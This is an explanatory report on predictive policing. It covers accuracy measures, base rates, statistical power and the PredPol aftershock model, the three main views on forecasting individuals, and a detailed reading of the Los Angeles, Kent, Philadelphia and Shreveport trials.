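# What evaluations of predictive policing show about forecasting individual behaviour with AI

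## What predictive policing is and how a forecast is tested

Predictive policing is the use of statistical models to estimate where crime is likely to happen, or who is likely to commit or suffer it, so that police can act beforehand. The term has never had a settled definition. Speakers at a 2024 National Academies workshop offered six (*Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches*, 2025), and the broadest would cover nearly any tool that gives officers information about a place or a person before a crime. In practice, programmes can be grouped by what they forecast.

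Place-based forecasting predicts where and when crime is likely, usually in small map squares or street blocks. *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (National Academies, 2025) describes an early tool that borrowed an idea from the study of earthquakes. A burglary raises the chance of more burglaries nearby soon afterward, much as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks, and the software marked the 500-by-500-foot squares where that risk was highest. Person-based forecasting predicts which individuals are likely to commit a crime or be the victim of one. In 2013, for example, Chicago police listed 426 people whom a model rated as most at risk of gun violence, based on who had been arrested with them.

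Person-based forecasting attracts most of the debate but is little used. In workshop slides titled *Person-Based Predictive Policing*, Hollywood (2024) put its presence in police operations at "near zero". Department size may partly explain this. Scott Mourtgos of the Salt Lake City police pointed out in the National Academies' *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (2025) that the famous examples come from big, well-resourced departments, while 40% of American departments employ fewer than ten officers.

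### Where the idea came from

Los Angeles usually gets the credit for originating predictive policing. By 2008 its police chief, William Bratton, was publicly discussing the use of analytics to anticipate gang violence, and he developed the concept with US Justice Department officials. The department's research arm, the National Institute of Justice, then paid for much of the early work. According to the institute's *Predictive Policing Symposiums*, seven police agencies won planning grants in 2009, including Los Angeles, New York, Boston and Chicago. Two went on to a second phase in 2011. Chicago received $1.5 million, and Shreveport, a much smaller department in Louisiana, received $516,474. The institute hired the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, to support and evaluate the projects, which is why so much of the evidence comes from RAND. In 2013 RAND also published a guide for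 police departments, which defined predictive policing as using analysis to "identify likely targets for police intervention" (quoted in Hollywood) and to prevent crime or solve past crimes.

Some police chiefs doubted from the start that predictive policing was new. The National Institute of Justice's *Predictive Policing* (2010) reported that advocates compared it to Walmart's use of sales data, which had taught the company to stock strawberry Pop-Tarts before a storm. Tom Casady, then police chief in Lincoln, Nebraska, replied that good analysts had long done similar work for the police, and that only the volume of data had changed.

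Departments have since largely dropped the name, perhaps partly because of the criticism it drew, but they have kept the tools. Federal agencies use them too. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a US Border Patrol programme in which AI scans licence-plate reader records and picks out vehicles to stop because their travel patterns look suspicious. A September 2026 post on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page quotes the news site 404 Media on Border Patrol units that analyse Americans' financial activity for the same purpose.

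### Three links to test

An evaluation of such a programme can examine whether the forecast is accurate, what police do with it, and what happens to crime and to the people concerned. A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, list several reasons an accurate forecast may achieve nothing. It may be too vague to act on. For example, knowing that a census block faces a higher risk some time next week does not help a sergeant plan a shift. Officers may also ignore the forecast, or follow it faithfully with a response that doesn't prevent crime.

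Researchers have studied the first link far more than the other two because it is the easiest to study. Anyone with old crime records can fit a model to the earlier years and check its forecasts against the later ones without changing what police do. Youngsub Lee of University College London and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of place-based forecasting. According to the National Academies, they classified six as randomized field tests and the other 155 as retrospective. The retrospective studies provide a good deal of evidence about how well forecasts predict crime, but almost none about what happens when police use them.

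### Measuring accuracy

In an invented example, 10 out of 1,000 people will suffer a gunshot wound in the coming year. A model flags 50 of the 1,000, including 5 of the 10 who will be wounded.

| | Shot | Not shot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 945 | 950 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the population to whom the event happens (here 10 in 1,000, or 1%). Precision is the share of flagged people to whom it happens (5 in 50, or 10%). Recall is the share of events that happen to flagged people (5 in 10, or 50%). The false positive rate is the share of people flagged among those to whom the event does not happen (45 in 990, or about 4.5%).

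All four figures describe the same model, but each gives a different impression of it. Flagged people face ten times the base rate, which is a real achievement, but nine in ten of them will not be shot, and half of the people who will be shot are not on the list. Accuracy, the share of all 1,000 people whom the model sorts correctly, is misleading here because this model scores 95%, while one that flagged nobody would score 99%.

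Lowering the cut-off misses fewer future victims but flags more people without cause. Suppose the police flag 200 people instead, and the list includes 8 of the 10 future victims. Recall rises to 80%, precision falls to 4%, and the number of people flagged without cause goes from 45 to 192. Which cut-off is better depends on what happens to the people flagged. It is tolerable to offer 192 people a job and a counsellor they didn't need, but not to stop them repeatedly in the street.

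The base rate puts a limit on all this, and the arithmetic is worth seeing once:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

With a recall of 50%, a false positive rate of 4.5% and a base rate of 1%, the formula gives the 10% precision in the table. If the event were ten times rarer, at one person in 1,000, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 1%. Serious violence is rare enough for this to matter in practice. Saunders and colleagues note that a person at "very high risk" of homicide might have a yearly risk of 1%.

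Calibration measures how closely predicted rates match actual rates, and it is separate from precision and recall. If the model gave each of the 50 flagged people a 10% risk, it was well calibrated for them, since 5 were shot. If it had given them each 30%, it would have overstated their risk threefold, but its precision and recall would have been the same. A model can also be well calibrated without being useful. For example, one that gave everyone a 1% risk would match the overall rate exactly but would not distinguish people at higher risk from anyone else.

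All of these measures score a model against its label, the recorded outcome it learns to predict, which may differ from the outcome people care about. A gunshot injury is usually recorded whoever the victim is, but an offence leads to an arrest only if police were there, or came later, and chose to make one. A model can therefore predict arrests well and still be a poor guide to offending. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who spoke at the workshop, similarly said that maps of calls for service, reported crimes and arrests can each give a different picture of the same city, because people differ in how readily they call the police and police differ in where they make arrests.

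A forecasting method can improve by a large percentage and still miss almost every case. Saunders and colleagues imagine a new method that raises the number of future killers correctly identified from 1 in 100,000 people to 6 in 100,000. That is a 500% gain, but by their reckoning the method would still miss nearly 99.5% of the killers. They do not show how they calculated the last figure, and it looks too high. It implies about 1,200 killers, whereas Chicago had 405 homicide victims in the year from March 2013, by Hollywood's count. If there were 405 killers, identifying six would still miss 98.5% of them.

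### Testing what happens when police act

In a randomized trial, chance decides which districts, days or people get the programme, so the groups differ only by chance at the outset. If crime later differs by more than chance would readily produce, the programme is the likely cause. What counts as "the programme" depends on the comparison, which reports of trials often fail to make clear. The Los Angeles trial compared two ways of choosing where to patrol, with patrols going either to squares picked by software or to squares picked by crime analysts. The Philadelphia trial compared districts where a dedicated car patrolled the forecast squares with districts that carried on as usual. Because those districts got the forecast and the extra patrol together, researchers could not tell which of them caused any fall in crime. Researchers can also mistake displacement for prevention if burglars move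 to nearby streets, so Lee's review ranked trials that checked for displacement above those that did not.

When nobody has randomized, researchers can try a matched comparison. They compare what happens to the people or places the programme picked with what happens to others it passed over that are similar in age, arrest history and so on. Saunders and colleagues did this for the Chicago list. Matching can't account for differences that aren't in the records. If a district commander knows that a certain man is in the middle of a feud but the database doesn't include it, the person matched to him isn't really comparable. Matching is harder still in person-based programmes, because the people with the highest scores are by construction unlike everyone else, and close matches for them may not exist.

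Before-and-after studies are even weaker evidence, though much of the early enthusiasm came from them. Richmond, Virginia, had a burst of random gunfire every New Year's Eve. In 2003 its police studied the past pattern and placed officers accordingly, and the National Institute of Justice reported a 47% fall in gunfire, a 246% rise in weapons seized and $15,000 saved. The analysis may have reduced the gunfire, but cold weather or an unusually bad previous year could also explain the fall, and there was no comparison city to help rule these out. The weapons figure measures police activity, not crime. Casady observed that the police already knew where the shooting happened each year and needed only the hour, so the forecast itself deserves only modest credit for any improvement.

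Auditors check a programme's data, scores and records of what officers did against the programme's own rules and the law. They can find that a list is out of date, that two stations apply it differently, or that nobody can explain why a given person is on it. The National Academies describe one such review, by the Los Angeles police department's inspector general, of a programme that ranked "chronic offenders" by points. The review raised concerns about inconsistent enforcement, opacity and a lack of accountability. A trial of crime rates would not have found these problems. But an audit on its own has no comparison group, so it can report that there is no evidence of a crime reduction but cannot show that crime was not reduced.

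### Why rare events defeat good trials

Randomization does not help much if there is too little crime to count. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. In *Was the pope to blame?*, Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020) calculated how far the Philadelphia experiment fell short of that level, even though the city's property crime rate was a third higher than that of Los Angeles.

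For three months, software picked three 500-foot squares per district for each daytime shift. At least one property crime occurred in the chosen squares on 3.3% of days in the five control districts and 1.3% of days in the five districts with a marked patrol car. This 60% reduction was not statistically significant because so few days had a crime. Five districts over 90 days make 450 district-days, of which roughly 15 had a crime in the control group and 6 in the marked-car group.

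Taylor and Ratcliffe put the trial's statistical power at about 14%. They estimated power with both a standard formula and simulations on the trial's own data. They also asked what would have given the trial adequate power, starting with doubling its length. The department might have allowed a trial that long if Pope Francis's visit to the city that autumn had not occupied its officers.

| Design | Power by formula | Power by simulation |
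|---|---|---|
| As run | 14% | 25% |
| Twice as long | 14% | 24% |
| 15 districts with marked cars, 5 controls | 24% | 36% |
| A city the size of London, 46 districts | 32% | 63% |
| Patrol areas 5 times larger | 36% | over 99% |
| Patrol areas 15 times larger | 85% | over 99% |

The pope's visit therefore does not explain the low statistical power. The researchers had randomized districts, and another 90 days in the same ten districts would have added little information about how districts differ from one another. Only larger patrol areas reached 80% power, and the two methods give different estimates of how much larger. Enlarging the areas also requires the generous assumptions that the added ground has as much crime as the worst squares and that one car deters crime as well over a wide area as over a small one. It would also put many more residents under police attention.

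A null result from a trial like this is therefore weak evidence that forecasting does nothing. RAND's evaluators calculated that their Shreveport trial could have detected only a fall in crime of 30% or more. Low power also casts doubt on positive results, because only a large apparent drop in crime is statistically significant in a small trial, and such drops tend to exaggerate the true effect.

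The same difficulty is worse in trials of person-based programmes. If a programme halved the 10% chance of being shot for people on the invented list, a trial would need roughly 430 flagged people in each of its two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, by the usual formula. If the outcome were homicide, with a yearly risk of 1%, it would need about 4,700 in each group. Chicago's list had 426 names, too few for either trial.

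## Three views of what the record shows

Most of the trials were too small to settle much, so people who know the record well still draw different conclusions from it. Most hold one of three views. Conditional supporters think police should use forecasts, of people as well as places, if the model is open to inspection, outsiders have tested it and officers respond sensibly. Help-only advocates think a forecast about a person can be good enough to decide who is offered help, but that police should not use it to decide whom to stop or watch. Opponents think the state should not act on forecasts about individuals, or should at least have to overcome a strong presumption against doing so.

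### Use forecasts, on conditions

Conditional supporters start from the fact that crime clusters, which few people dispute. A small share of addresses and a small share of people account for much of a city's serious violence, so police who spread their attention evenly waste a lot of it. *The Logic of Data Bias and its Impact on Place-based Predictive Policing* (Brantingham, 2018) describes the aim as reducing uncertainty, so that police can put their resources where they have the best chance of disrupting opportunities for crime. Brantingham, an anthropologist, and the computer scientist George Mohler developed PredPol, software modelled on earthquake aftershocks. They hoped a visible patrol in the right place would deter offenders without officers having to confront anyone.

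Conditional supporters also argue that police predict anyway. Jerry Ratcliffe, a researcher on the Philadelphia experiment, told the National Academies workshop that sergeants have always sent extra officers to areas they thought crime-prone, with biases of their own and little transparency. "The comparison point is not no policing," Ratcliffe said. Scott Mourtgos applied the same reasoning to predictions about people. Officers already use past encounters to judge who is dangerous. He asked the workshop whether we would rather have those predictions "in people's heads" or in a transparent system whose algorithm and data we can examine.

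The question is a good one, but it favours only models that outsiders can examine. Chicago declined to disclose the variables behind its scores, according to R Street, a think tank in Washington. A mistake on a list can also mislead far more officers than a mistaken hunch, because a list can go to every patrol car in a city, whereas a hunch is shared among only a few colleagues. Mourtgos acknowledged that an officer who sees a high threat score before meeting someone may use force that the officer would not otherwise have used.

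The fullest defence of forecasting comes from Richard Berk, a statistician and criminologist at the University of Pennsylvania who helped develop a domestic-violence forecasting tool for the Los Angeles County sheriff. In *Artificial Intelligence, Predictive Policing, and Risk Assessment for Law Enforcement* (2020), Berk argues that forecasting should be compared with current practice, not perfection. He responds to the criticism that complex models are black boxes by pointing out that "the human brain is a black box too". Magistrates often give no reasons for detaining one person and releasing another, and parole boards decide behind closed doors. An analyst can add ten years to a person's age in a model, keep everything else the same and see whether the forecast changes, but nobody can test a magistrate's decision that way. Berk returned to the comparison in *Demystifying AI in Criminal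 Justice* (2025), concluding that human performance "can be a pretty low bar".

Berk adds that using a model can make officials state how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed case, a trade-off they would otherwise leave vague. If they accept three, the designer can build that ratio into the algorithm, and the public can argue about whether three is right. Berk also thinks good risk assessment could greatly reduce incarceration, for example by sending some people rated low-risk to drug treatment instead of jail.

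Bad data can distort a forecast and officials can misuse it, but Berk argues that a forecast does "no real harm", and brings no benefit, until somebody acts on it. Berk therefore thinks remedies should go where they will do the most good, which is seldom the algorithm. Berk also thinks critics forget the victims. Philadelphia had 361 homicide victims in the year before the review, most of them African Americans from poor neighbourhoods. If police stayed away from such places for fear of bias, Berk argues, they would fail the people who most need protection.

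Jillian Snider of R Street, writing in July 2026, put predictive policing in an "adopt with caution" category. Her conditions are independent validation, audits for bias, a human who makes the final decision, and a response better than enforcement alone. She prefers methods that explain why a place is risky. Risk terrain modelling, for example, maps features such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings, which a city can do something about. Thomas Abt, a researcher on violence reduction, advised the workshop to welcome new technology of any kind if it narrows government intrusion and to scrutinise it harder if it widens that intrusion.

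People in this camp disagree about whether focused deterrence, in which police and community partners warn people at high risk of violence and offer them help, counts as predictive policing. Snider treats it as person-based prediction done well. Abt says it is not generally considered predictive policing, because it uses simple analysis and limited data about actual criminal conduct. If Abt is right, the success of focused deterrence is evidence for concentrating on a few people, but not for using an algorithm to choose them.

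### Use forecasts of people only to offer help

If the harm comes from the response, as Berk says, the choice of response may matter more than the choice of model. Help-only advocates accept this and conclude that someone other than the police should respond.

Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022) base their argument in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* on a model that predicts who will be shot in Chicago. They chose to predict victims rather than offenders because gunshot injuries are a more reliable label than arrests. There is no record of all the true offenders, so nobody could measure how far a model trained on arrests misjudged offending. A model of victims can estimate each group's average risk correctly even if police records over-represent some groups, but it will still miss victims who have had little contact with police.

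The rest of their argument is that a mistaken offer of help costs far less than mistaken police attention, which can be put as a rough test. Acting on a list is worthwhile if

precision × benefit to a correctly flagged person > (1 − precision) × cost to a wrongly flagged person

The invented list of 50 people has 10% precision, so the benefit must be more than nine times the burden. That is easy to satisfy if the burden is an unwanted phone call plus the price of a service, and much harder if it is a year of repeated stops.

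Heller and colleagues give two further reasons not to use their forecasts for enforcement. A person likely to be shot is not necessarily likely to shoot, and they have no data to justify treating the two risks as interchangeable. A forecast alone may also not meet the legal standards for a stop or an arrest, especially if police actions can raise someone's score.

But they don't think ignoring the forecasts is the safe course. Outreach workers know things that police records lack, but they can't refer people they have never met, and their organisations have reason to choose clients who are easy to find and cheap to serve. READI Chicago, a programme for men at very high risk of gun violence, took referrals from both outreach workers and a model related to the one in the paper. Community organisations offered the men the model identified a place that they were free to refuse, and nobody passed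 information about these men to law enforcement.

Andrew Ferguson belongs only partly in this camp. He is scathing about the police programmes in Chicago and Los Angeles: "It failed in design, it failed in practice, it weakened police departments." But at the closing session, summarised in the National Academies' *Moving Forward* (2025), he said that identifying people or places at risk was unproblematic. He objects to what is done next, and would rather give the findings, and the money, to trusted local people who can address the causes of the risk. Unlike strict help-only advocates, he is open to police use if it responds to culpable acts, passes audits and never serves as grounds for a stop.

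The help-only view has weaknesses. Heller and colleagues concede that even a well-meant offer of help could stigmatise someone or put them in danger if others learn why it was made. The view also depends on a barrier between the service and the police that a future mayor could remove. Conditional supporters can reply that some violent people will refuse any offer, which is why focused deterrence keeps enforcement as an option.

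### Do not act on forecasts of individuals

The most systematic case against forecasting people is *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), by four researchers at Princeton and Microsoft. They coined the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and then make a decision about that individual based on the prediction. They explicitly exclude PredPol because it sends police to places. They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight closely, including COMPAS, which courts use to predict re-arrest, and tools for hiring, lending and child protection.

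None of the eight is a police list, so whether the argument applies to policing depends on how closely police lists fit its definition. Chicago's list fits fairly well, because it used a statistical model to select named people by their future risk. Los Angeles ranked people by a hand-written points formula, which arguably isn't machine learning. Wang and colleagues make seven objections, and say their critique applies more strongly the closer a system comes to their definition.

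Good predictions may not lead to good decisions. A college may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but tutoring won't help if the student is leaving because the family is moving. Two men with the same risk of being shot might need different help if one is in a feud and the other has an abusive partner. The decision can also change the outcome. For example, a court may set a high bail because it predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and the high bail can make reoffending more likely. Wang and colleagues looked for real policy problems that need only a prediction, as deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a weather forecast. They found none, although other researchers had argued that such problems exist.

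The label a model is trained to predict, such as an arrest, is often a poor measure of the outcome that matters. Heller and colleagues partly answer this objection by predicting gunshot injuries, but a police force that wants to know who will commit burglary can't do the same.

A model can also be wrong when officials use it in a place that differs from those its data came from. The Public Safety Assessment, a pre-trial tool, drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions, but in some places that adopted it, the rate of violent reoffending was less than a tenth of the rate in those data. Its risk thresholds were therefore badly wrong there, and courts detained too many people. Existing policies can also distort a model's predictions. One hospital model predicted a low risk of readmission for asthma patients, who did well because doctors sent them to intensive care.

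Wang and colleagues also doubt that anyone can predict social outcomes accurately, with or without machine learning. Some of their reasons are practical, such as how little of a person's life a model can observe. Others are more fundamental, such as the possibility that a crime may be a spur-of-the-moment act that nothing in the person's past would predict. This objection depends more than the others on how well models perform.

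Their fifth objection is that no algorithm can remove certain differences between groups. Suppose that 20 in 1,000 people in one group will be shot, and 10 in 1,000 in another. A model flags half the future victims in each group, and 10% of the people it flags in each are later shot, so it seems to treat the groups alike. In the higher-risk group it flags 100 people, 90 of them wrongly, for a false positive rate of about 9.2%. In the other it flags 50 people, 45 of them wrongly, for a rate of about 4.5%. Someone who will not be shot is therefore about twice as likely to be flagged in the first group. Berk accepts the same mathematics and concludes that legislatures must choose which kind of fairness they want. Wang and colleagues conclude that the remedy often lies outside the algorithm, such as helping defendants get to court instead of punishing them for a predicted failure to appear.

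People also need a way to contest mistakes, which requires an explanation, access to the data and someone to review the appeal. These take money and staff time, which reduces the efficiency that was the reason for buying the system. Wang and colleagues cite the Dutch welfare scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused 30,000 parents of fraud and the government eventually resigned.

The last objection is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. COMPAS asks defendants whether they agree that some people deserve a beating, and a defendant can easily work out which answer to give. The objection seems the weakest of the seven against a police list, since few people can alter their arrest records. But they could avoid reporting crimes if they thought contact with police would raise their scores.

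Wang and colleagues report some evidence for every objection in all eight of their cases, though they call it partial or circumstantial for more than half of the 56 combinations of objection and case. They attribute these gaps largely to developers' secrecy. Their conclusion is also milder than their title suggests. They consider such systems illegitimate by default, but let developers argue that theirs avoids the flaws, and supply 27 questions for them to answer first. They demand more of a system that imposes a burden, such as detention, than of one that offers an opportunity. A voluntary programme like READI might pass, so their position is closer to that of Heller and colleagues than to that of campaigners for a complete ban. All four later wrote *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* with 31 other researchers (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), and its title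 also suggests that they want to repair these systems more than abolish them.

Wang and colleagues disagree with Berk mainly about the standard a model should meet. Berk asks whether it outperforms the officials it would assist. They ask whether it delivers the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers promised, because the public accepted it on those terms. A mediocre model could easily meet Berk's standard without meeting theirs.

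### Harcourt's case against profiling

Bernard Harcourt, a law professor, made a different argument in his 2007 book *Against Prediction*, one that does not depend on the forecasts being wrong. Shalizi explains in *Harcourt contra divinationem* that Harcourt imagines a population in which members of a minority with some visible trait are more likely to be criminals. Whether concentrating police on that minority reduces crime depends on elasticity, meaning how much each group's offending changes when policing changes, even though officers would catch more offenders per stop.

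In an invented example, a minority of 1,000 people commits 100 crimes a year and a majority of 9,000 commits 450, so the minority offends at twice the rate. Police first divide their time equally per person, then double the time they spend on the minority, which leaves 11% less for the majority.

| | Minority's crimes | Majority's crimes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal policing | 100 | 450 | 550 |
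| Profiling, both groups respond equally (elasticity 0.2) | 80 | 460 | 540 |
| Profiling, minority responds less (0.1 against 0.4) | 90 | 470 | 560 |

In the last row profiling raises crime, even though the police were right about who offends more. The break-even point here depends on the ratio of offending rates. Because the minority offends at twice the majority's rate, profiling raises crime only if the minority's elasticity is less than half the majority's. The argument is therefore weaker where offending is very concentrated. If the people on a short list offended at 50 times the usual rate, profiling them would raise crime only if their elasticity were less than a fiftieth of everyone else's. The sociologist Peter Moskos, reviewing the book, found the idea intriguing "but more as theory than as practice".

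Moskos summarises two other objections from Harcourt. The first is that profiling distorts the racial make-up of prisons, because police who watch one group more closely catch a larger share of its offenders. The second is that profiling leads people to see a person's risk, as well as what the person has done, as a just reason for punishment.

Campaigners state the moral objection more bluntly. In April 2025 Statewatch, a civil liberties group, published documents on a British government project to predict who will commit murder. Greater Manchester Police had shared data on 100,000 to 500,000 people for the project, including victims and witnesses, and officials expected markers of mental health, addiction and disability to have "significant predictive power". Sofia Lyall, a Statewatch researcher, objected to systems that "profile people as criminals before they've done anything" and called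 building such a tool "deeply wrong". Amnesty International and the criminal justice group Fair Trials have also called for bans. The European Union now prohibits some forecasts of individual offending.

Lyall separately claims that crime-prediction systems are inherently flawed. Better models might overcome this objection, but they would not overcome the objection that it is wrong to treat a person as a suspect because of what similar people have done. People who want predictions used only to offer help can partly agree with that second objection, since offering help need not involve treating anyone as a suspect.

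### What would favour each view

Evidence cannot settle whether judging people by forecasts is wrong in principle, but it bears on most of the other disagreements. Evidence about patrols matters little to the help-only view or to Wang and colleagues' argument, which is only about individuals.

| Question | Favours conditional supporters | Favours help-only advocates | Favours opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
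| Do patrols guided by forecasts reduce crime? | They do, and by more than the same patrols without a forecast | Little bearing | They don't, or they raise crime elsewhere, as Harcourt feared |
| How accurately can a model forecast a person's violence or victimization? | Well enough for both | Well enough for victimization only | Too poorly for either |
| Does acting on a forecast about a person reduce violence? | Police action does | Services do, and police action doesn't | Neither does |
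| Do forecasts feed on themselves? | Little, or designers can correct it | Mainly when the label is an arrest | Strongly, whatever the label |
| What happens to flagged people? | Police contact does them little harm | Police contact harms them, and offers of help don't | Even offers stigmatise them, or the list ends up with police |
| What would far more capable AI change? | It would fix most errors, and police could use the gains | It would find more people who need help, but police mistakes would stay costly | Little, because the trouble lies in labels, chance and the response |
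| Which safeguards work? | Testing, audits and disclosure | Keeping forecasts away from police | Only bans |

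## Do police patrols guided by forecasts reduce crime?

Concentrating patrols on hot spots, the small places where much of an area's recorded crime happens, reduces crime. Police can find those places with an ordinary map of past offences, and none of the main trials has shown that forecasting software improves on such a map. In Los Angeles, an algorithm picked better map squares to patrol than police analysts did, but the evidence that crime fell further as a result is weak.

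The evidence for hot-spot patrols themselves is much stronger. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) cites a review in which 80% of hot-spot programmes reported noteworthy falls in crime and disorder. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department service that rates crime programmes, classes the practice as "effective" against crime overall. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier Philadelphia trial in which new recruits patrolled 60 hot spots on foot for 16 hours a day, five days a week. Crime there was 23% lower than in 60 comparable hot spots without the patrols. The researchers identified all 120 hot spots by counting three years of past crimes and giving recent years more weight.

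Few departments can provide 16 hours of patrol a day. Mohler and colleagues think one or two hours is realistic, and they hoped to prevent more crime per hour by choosing better squares to patrol.

### How the aftershock model works

The model behind PredPol gives every map square an expected number of crimes per day, made up of a steady background rate and a temporary addition for each recent crime:

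expected rate = μ + sum over past crimes of θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since that crime)

Here μ is the square's background rate, which the software estimates from the past year's crimes. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime directly sets off, and ω controls how fast the extra risk fades. In the version Mohler and colleagues tested, a crime raised the risk only in its own 150-by-150-metre square.

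If θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day, each burglary triggers an average of 0.2 further burglaries, after an average delay of ten days. Consider a quiet square with a background rate of 0.01 crimes per day, or one every 100 days. The day after a burglary, its rate is 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.1 × e^(−0.1), or about 0.028, nearly triple the background rate. The rate falls to 0.020 after a week and 0.011 after a month. A busier square with a background rate of 0.03 and no recent crime ranks above the quiet one even on the day after the burglary.

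Nobody can observe which burglaries are aftershocks, so the software estimates this in two alternating steps. It starts with guesses for μ, θ and ω and calculates how likely each crime is to be an aftershock of each earlier one. If a second burglary happens in the quiet square a day after the first, the aftershock part supplies 0.018 of the total rate of 0.028, so the chance that it is an aftershock is about 64%. The software then uses these probabilities to improve its guesses, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. In the trials it did this every morning and marked the 20 squares with the highest rates for each shift.

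### Software against analysts in Los Angeles and Kent

Mohler and colleagues first tested only how accurately the forecasts predicted crime. In two divisions of Kent Police in England, an analyst and the algorithm each marked 20 map squares per shift for 58 days, and officers saw neither set. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, officers received one set or the other at random, so the researchers scored each method on the days when officers had the other method's squares. They also calculated how accurate a simple map of the past seven days' crimes would have been.

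| Share of crimes inside the marked squares | Algorithm | Analyst | Seven-day map | Random squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |

The algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as large a share of crimes as the analysts did, differences that would rarely arise by chance. It also saved work, since the Kent analyst spent three to four hours a day studying known offenders and recent crimes, and the Los Angeles analysts spent one and a half to two. Even so, the Kent and Southwest analysts did not do detectably better than the seven-day map.

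The analyst's map used only seven days of crime data, which is little to go on, and the trial did not compare the algorithm with a better map. The algorithm used a full year of data, and its choices changed little from day to day. In Southwest, 97% of its squares reappeared the next day and 62% were still there a month later, compared with 27% and 3% of the analyst's. Much of the algorithm's advantage may therefore have come from staying with long-term hot spots while the analyst followed the latest burglaries. A simple count of the year's crimes might have found many of the same squares. Mohler and colleagues reply that similar models have beaten standard hot-spot maps in retrospective tests, including one on homicide, but those tests could not show whether the difference makes patrols more effective.

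The field trial covered three Los Angeles divisions between November 2011 and January 2013, for a total of 510 days of patrol. Each day, a division's officers received either the analyst's map or the algorithm's, chosen at random. The two maps looked identical, and neither officers nor commanders knew which was in use. Officers were told to "get in the box" when they had time, and they used their own judgement once there.

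The best-known result is that patrols using the algorithm cut crime by 7.4%. This compares them with no patrols in the marked squares, a condition the trial did not include. Mohler and colleagues estimated the reduction with a regression that related the daily number of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars in a whole division to the minutes officers spent in the marked squares. On algorithm days, each extra 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. At the average amount of patrol, this comes to 4.3 fewer crimes a week, out of an estimated 58 if nobody had patrolled the squares. CrimeSolutions, which rates the programme "promising", wrongly presents the 7.4% as a reduction compared with the analysts' patrols.

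On analyst days, the same calculation gave about half a crime fewer per 1,000 minutes, which was not statistically significant. This does not show that the algorithm's patrols worked better, which would require a significant difference between the two estimates. Mohler and colleagues do not test that difference, but going by their standard errors, it is only about 0.8 times its own standard error, and significance would require about 2 times.

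In the two divisions where the randomized comparison can be made, crime was nearly the same on algorithm days and analyst days. Foothill had 346 crimes on its 62 algorithm days and 347 on its 62 analyst days. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 crimes a day with the algorithm and 8.9 with the analyst. The published totals for Southwest leave out some analyst shifts, so they don't allow the same comparison. The similar totals don't rule out an advantage for the algorithm. Even if it was twice as effective per minute of patrol, it would have prevented only about 0.3 more crimes per division per day, too few for a trial of this length to detect reliably.

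The regression has another weakness, because the maps were assigned at random but the time officers spent in the squares was not. Officers went when they were free, and they would have been free less often on days with many crimes. Some of the link between more patrol and less crime could therefore exist because crime kept officers out of the squares.

The trial did not demonstrate that the algorithm's patrols prevented more crime than the analysts' patrols, though they may well have. The best argument that they did is that the two parts of the study agree. The algorithm was up to about twice as accurate as the analysts, and its patrols appeared to prevent about twice as much crime. If a patrol prevents a fixed share of the crime that would have happened around it, it is reasonable to infer that more accurate forecasts lead to more prevention.

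Most of the researchers also had ties to PredPol, the company selling the software. Mohler and Brantingham co-founded it, and three others sat on its board of advisers, as they disclose in the acknowledgements. The remaining two worked for the police forces in the study. Officers did not know whose map they had, so these interests could hardly have affected the patrols, but they could have affected which comparison the researchers emphasised. For example, the researchers project that the algorithm would save Los Angeles $17.3 million a year, again compared with no patrol. By the same method, the analysts' patrols would save $8.2 million.

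### A forecast map against an ordinary map in Shreveport

Shreveport's trial came closest to testing what a forecast adds to a conventional crime map. For seven months in 2012, three randomly chosen police districts sent special patrols to 400-foot squares where a statistical model predicted at least a 40% chance of a property crime in the coming month. The model used past crimes, calls about disorder, juvenile arrests and the season. Three control districts also ran special patrols against property crime, but sent them to clusters of recent offences on conventional maps. Both groups had money for overtime.

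RAND's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014) compared property crime in districts with and without forecasts against the same months of the previous year. It fell by about 40 offences per district with the forecasts and by about 24 without them. The difference of 16 has a standard error of 54, so the data are compatible with effects from about 120 fewer crimes per district to about 90 more. The trial could have detected only a fall of about 30% or more, so its result is weak evidence about whether the forecasts helped.

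The department also delivered the programme unevenly. Commanders were supposed to agree on tactics at monthly meetings, which never took place. One command, which ran two of the three forecast districts, put two officers in each car, excused them from routine calls and gave them a dedicated sergeant. In the other, officers rode alone, also answered routine calls, and concentrated on drugs and truancy. Officers' hours on the programme fell from 1,316 in July to 351 in December, partly because overtime volunteers were hard to find.

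In the first four months, property crime in the more active command fell by 35% relative to its control districts. RAND warns against reading much into this. The analysis was exploratory, the two groups had differed by similar amounts in earlier years, and the difference reversed in November and December. Even if the drop was real, the patrols are a more likely cause than the forecast, because the other command had the same kind of map and saw no such fall.

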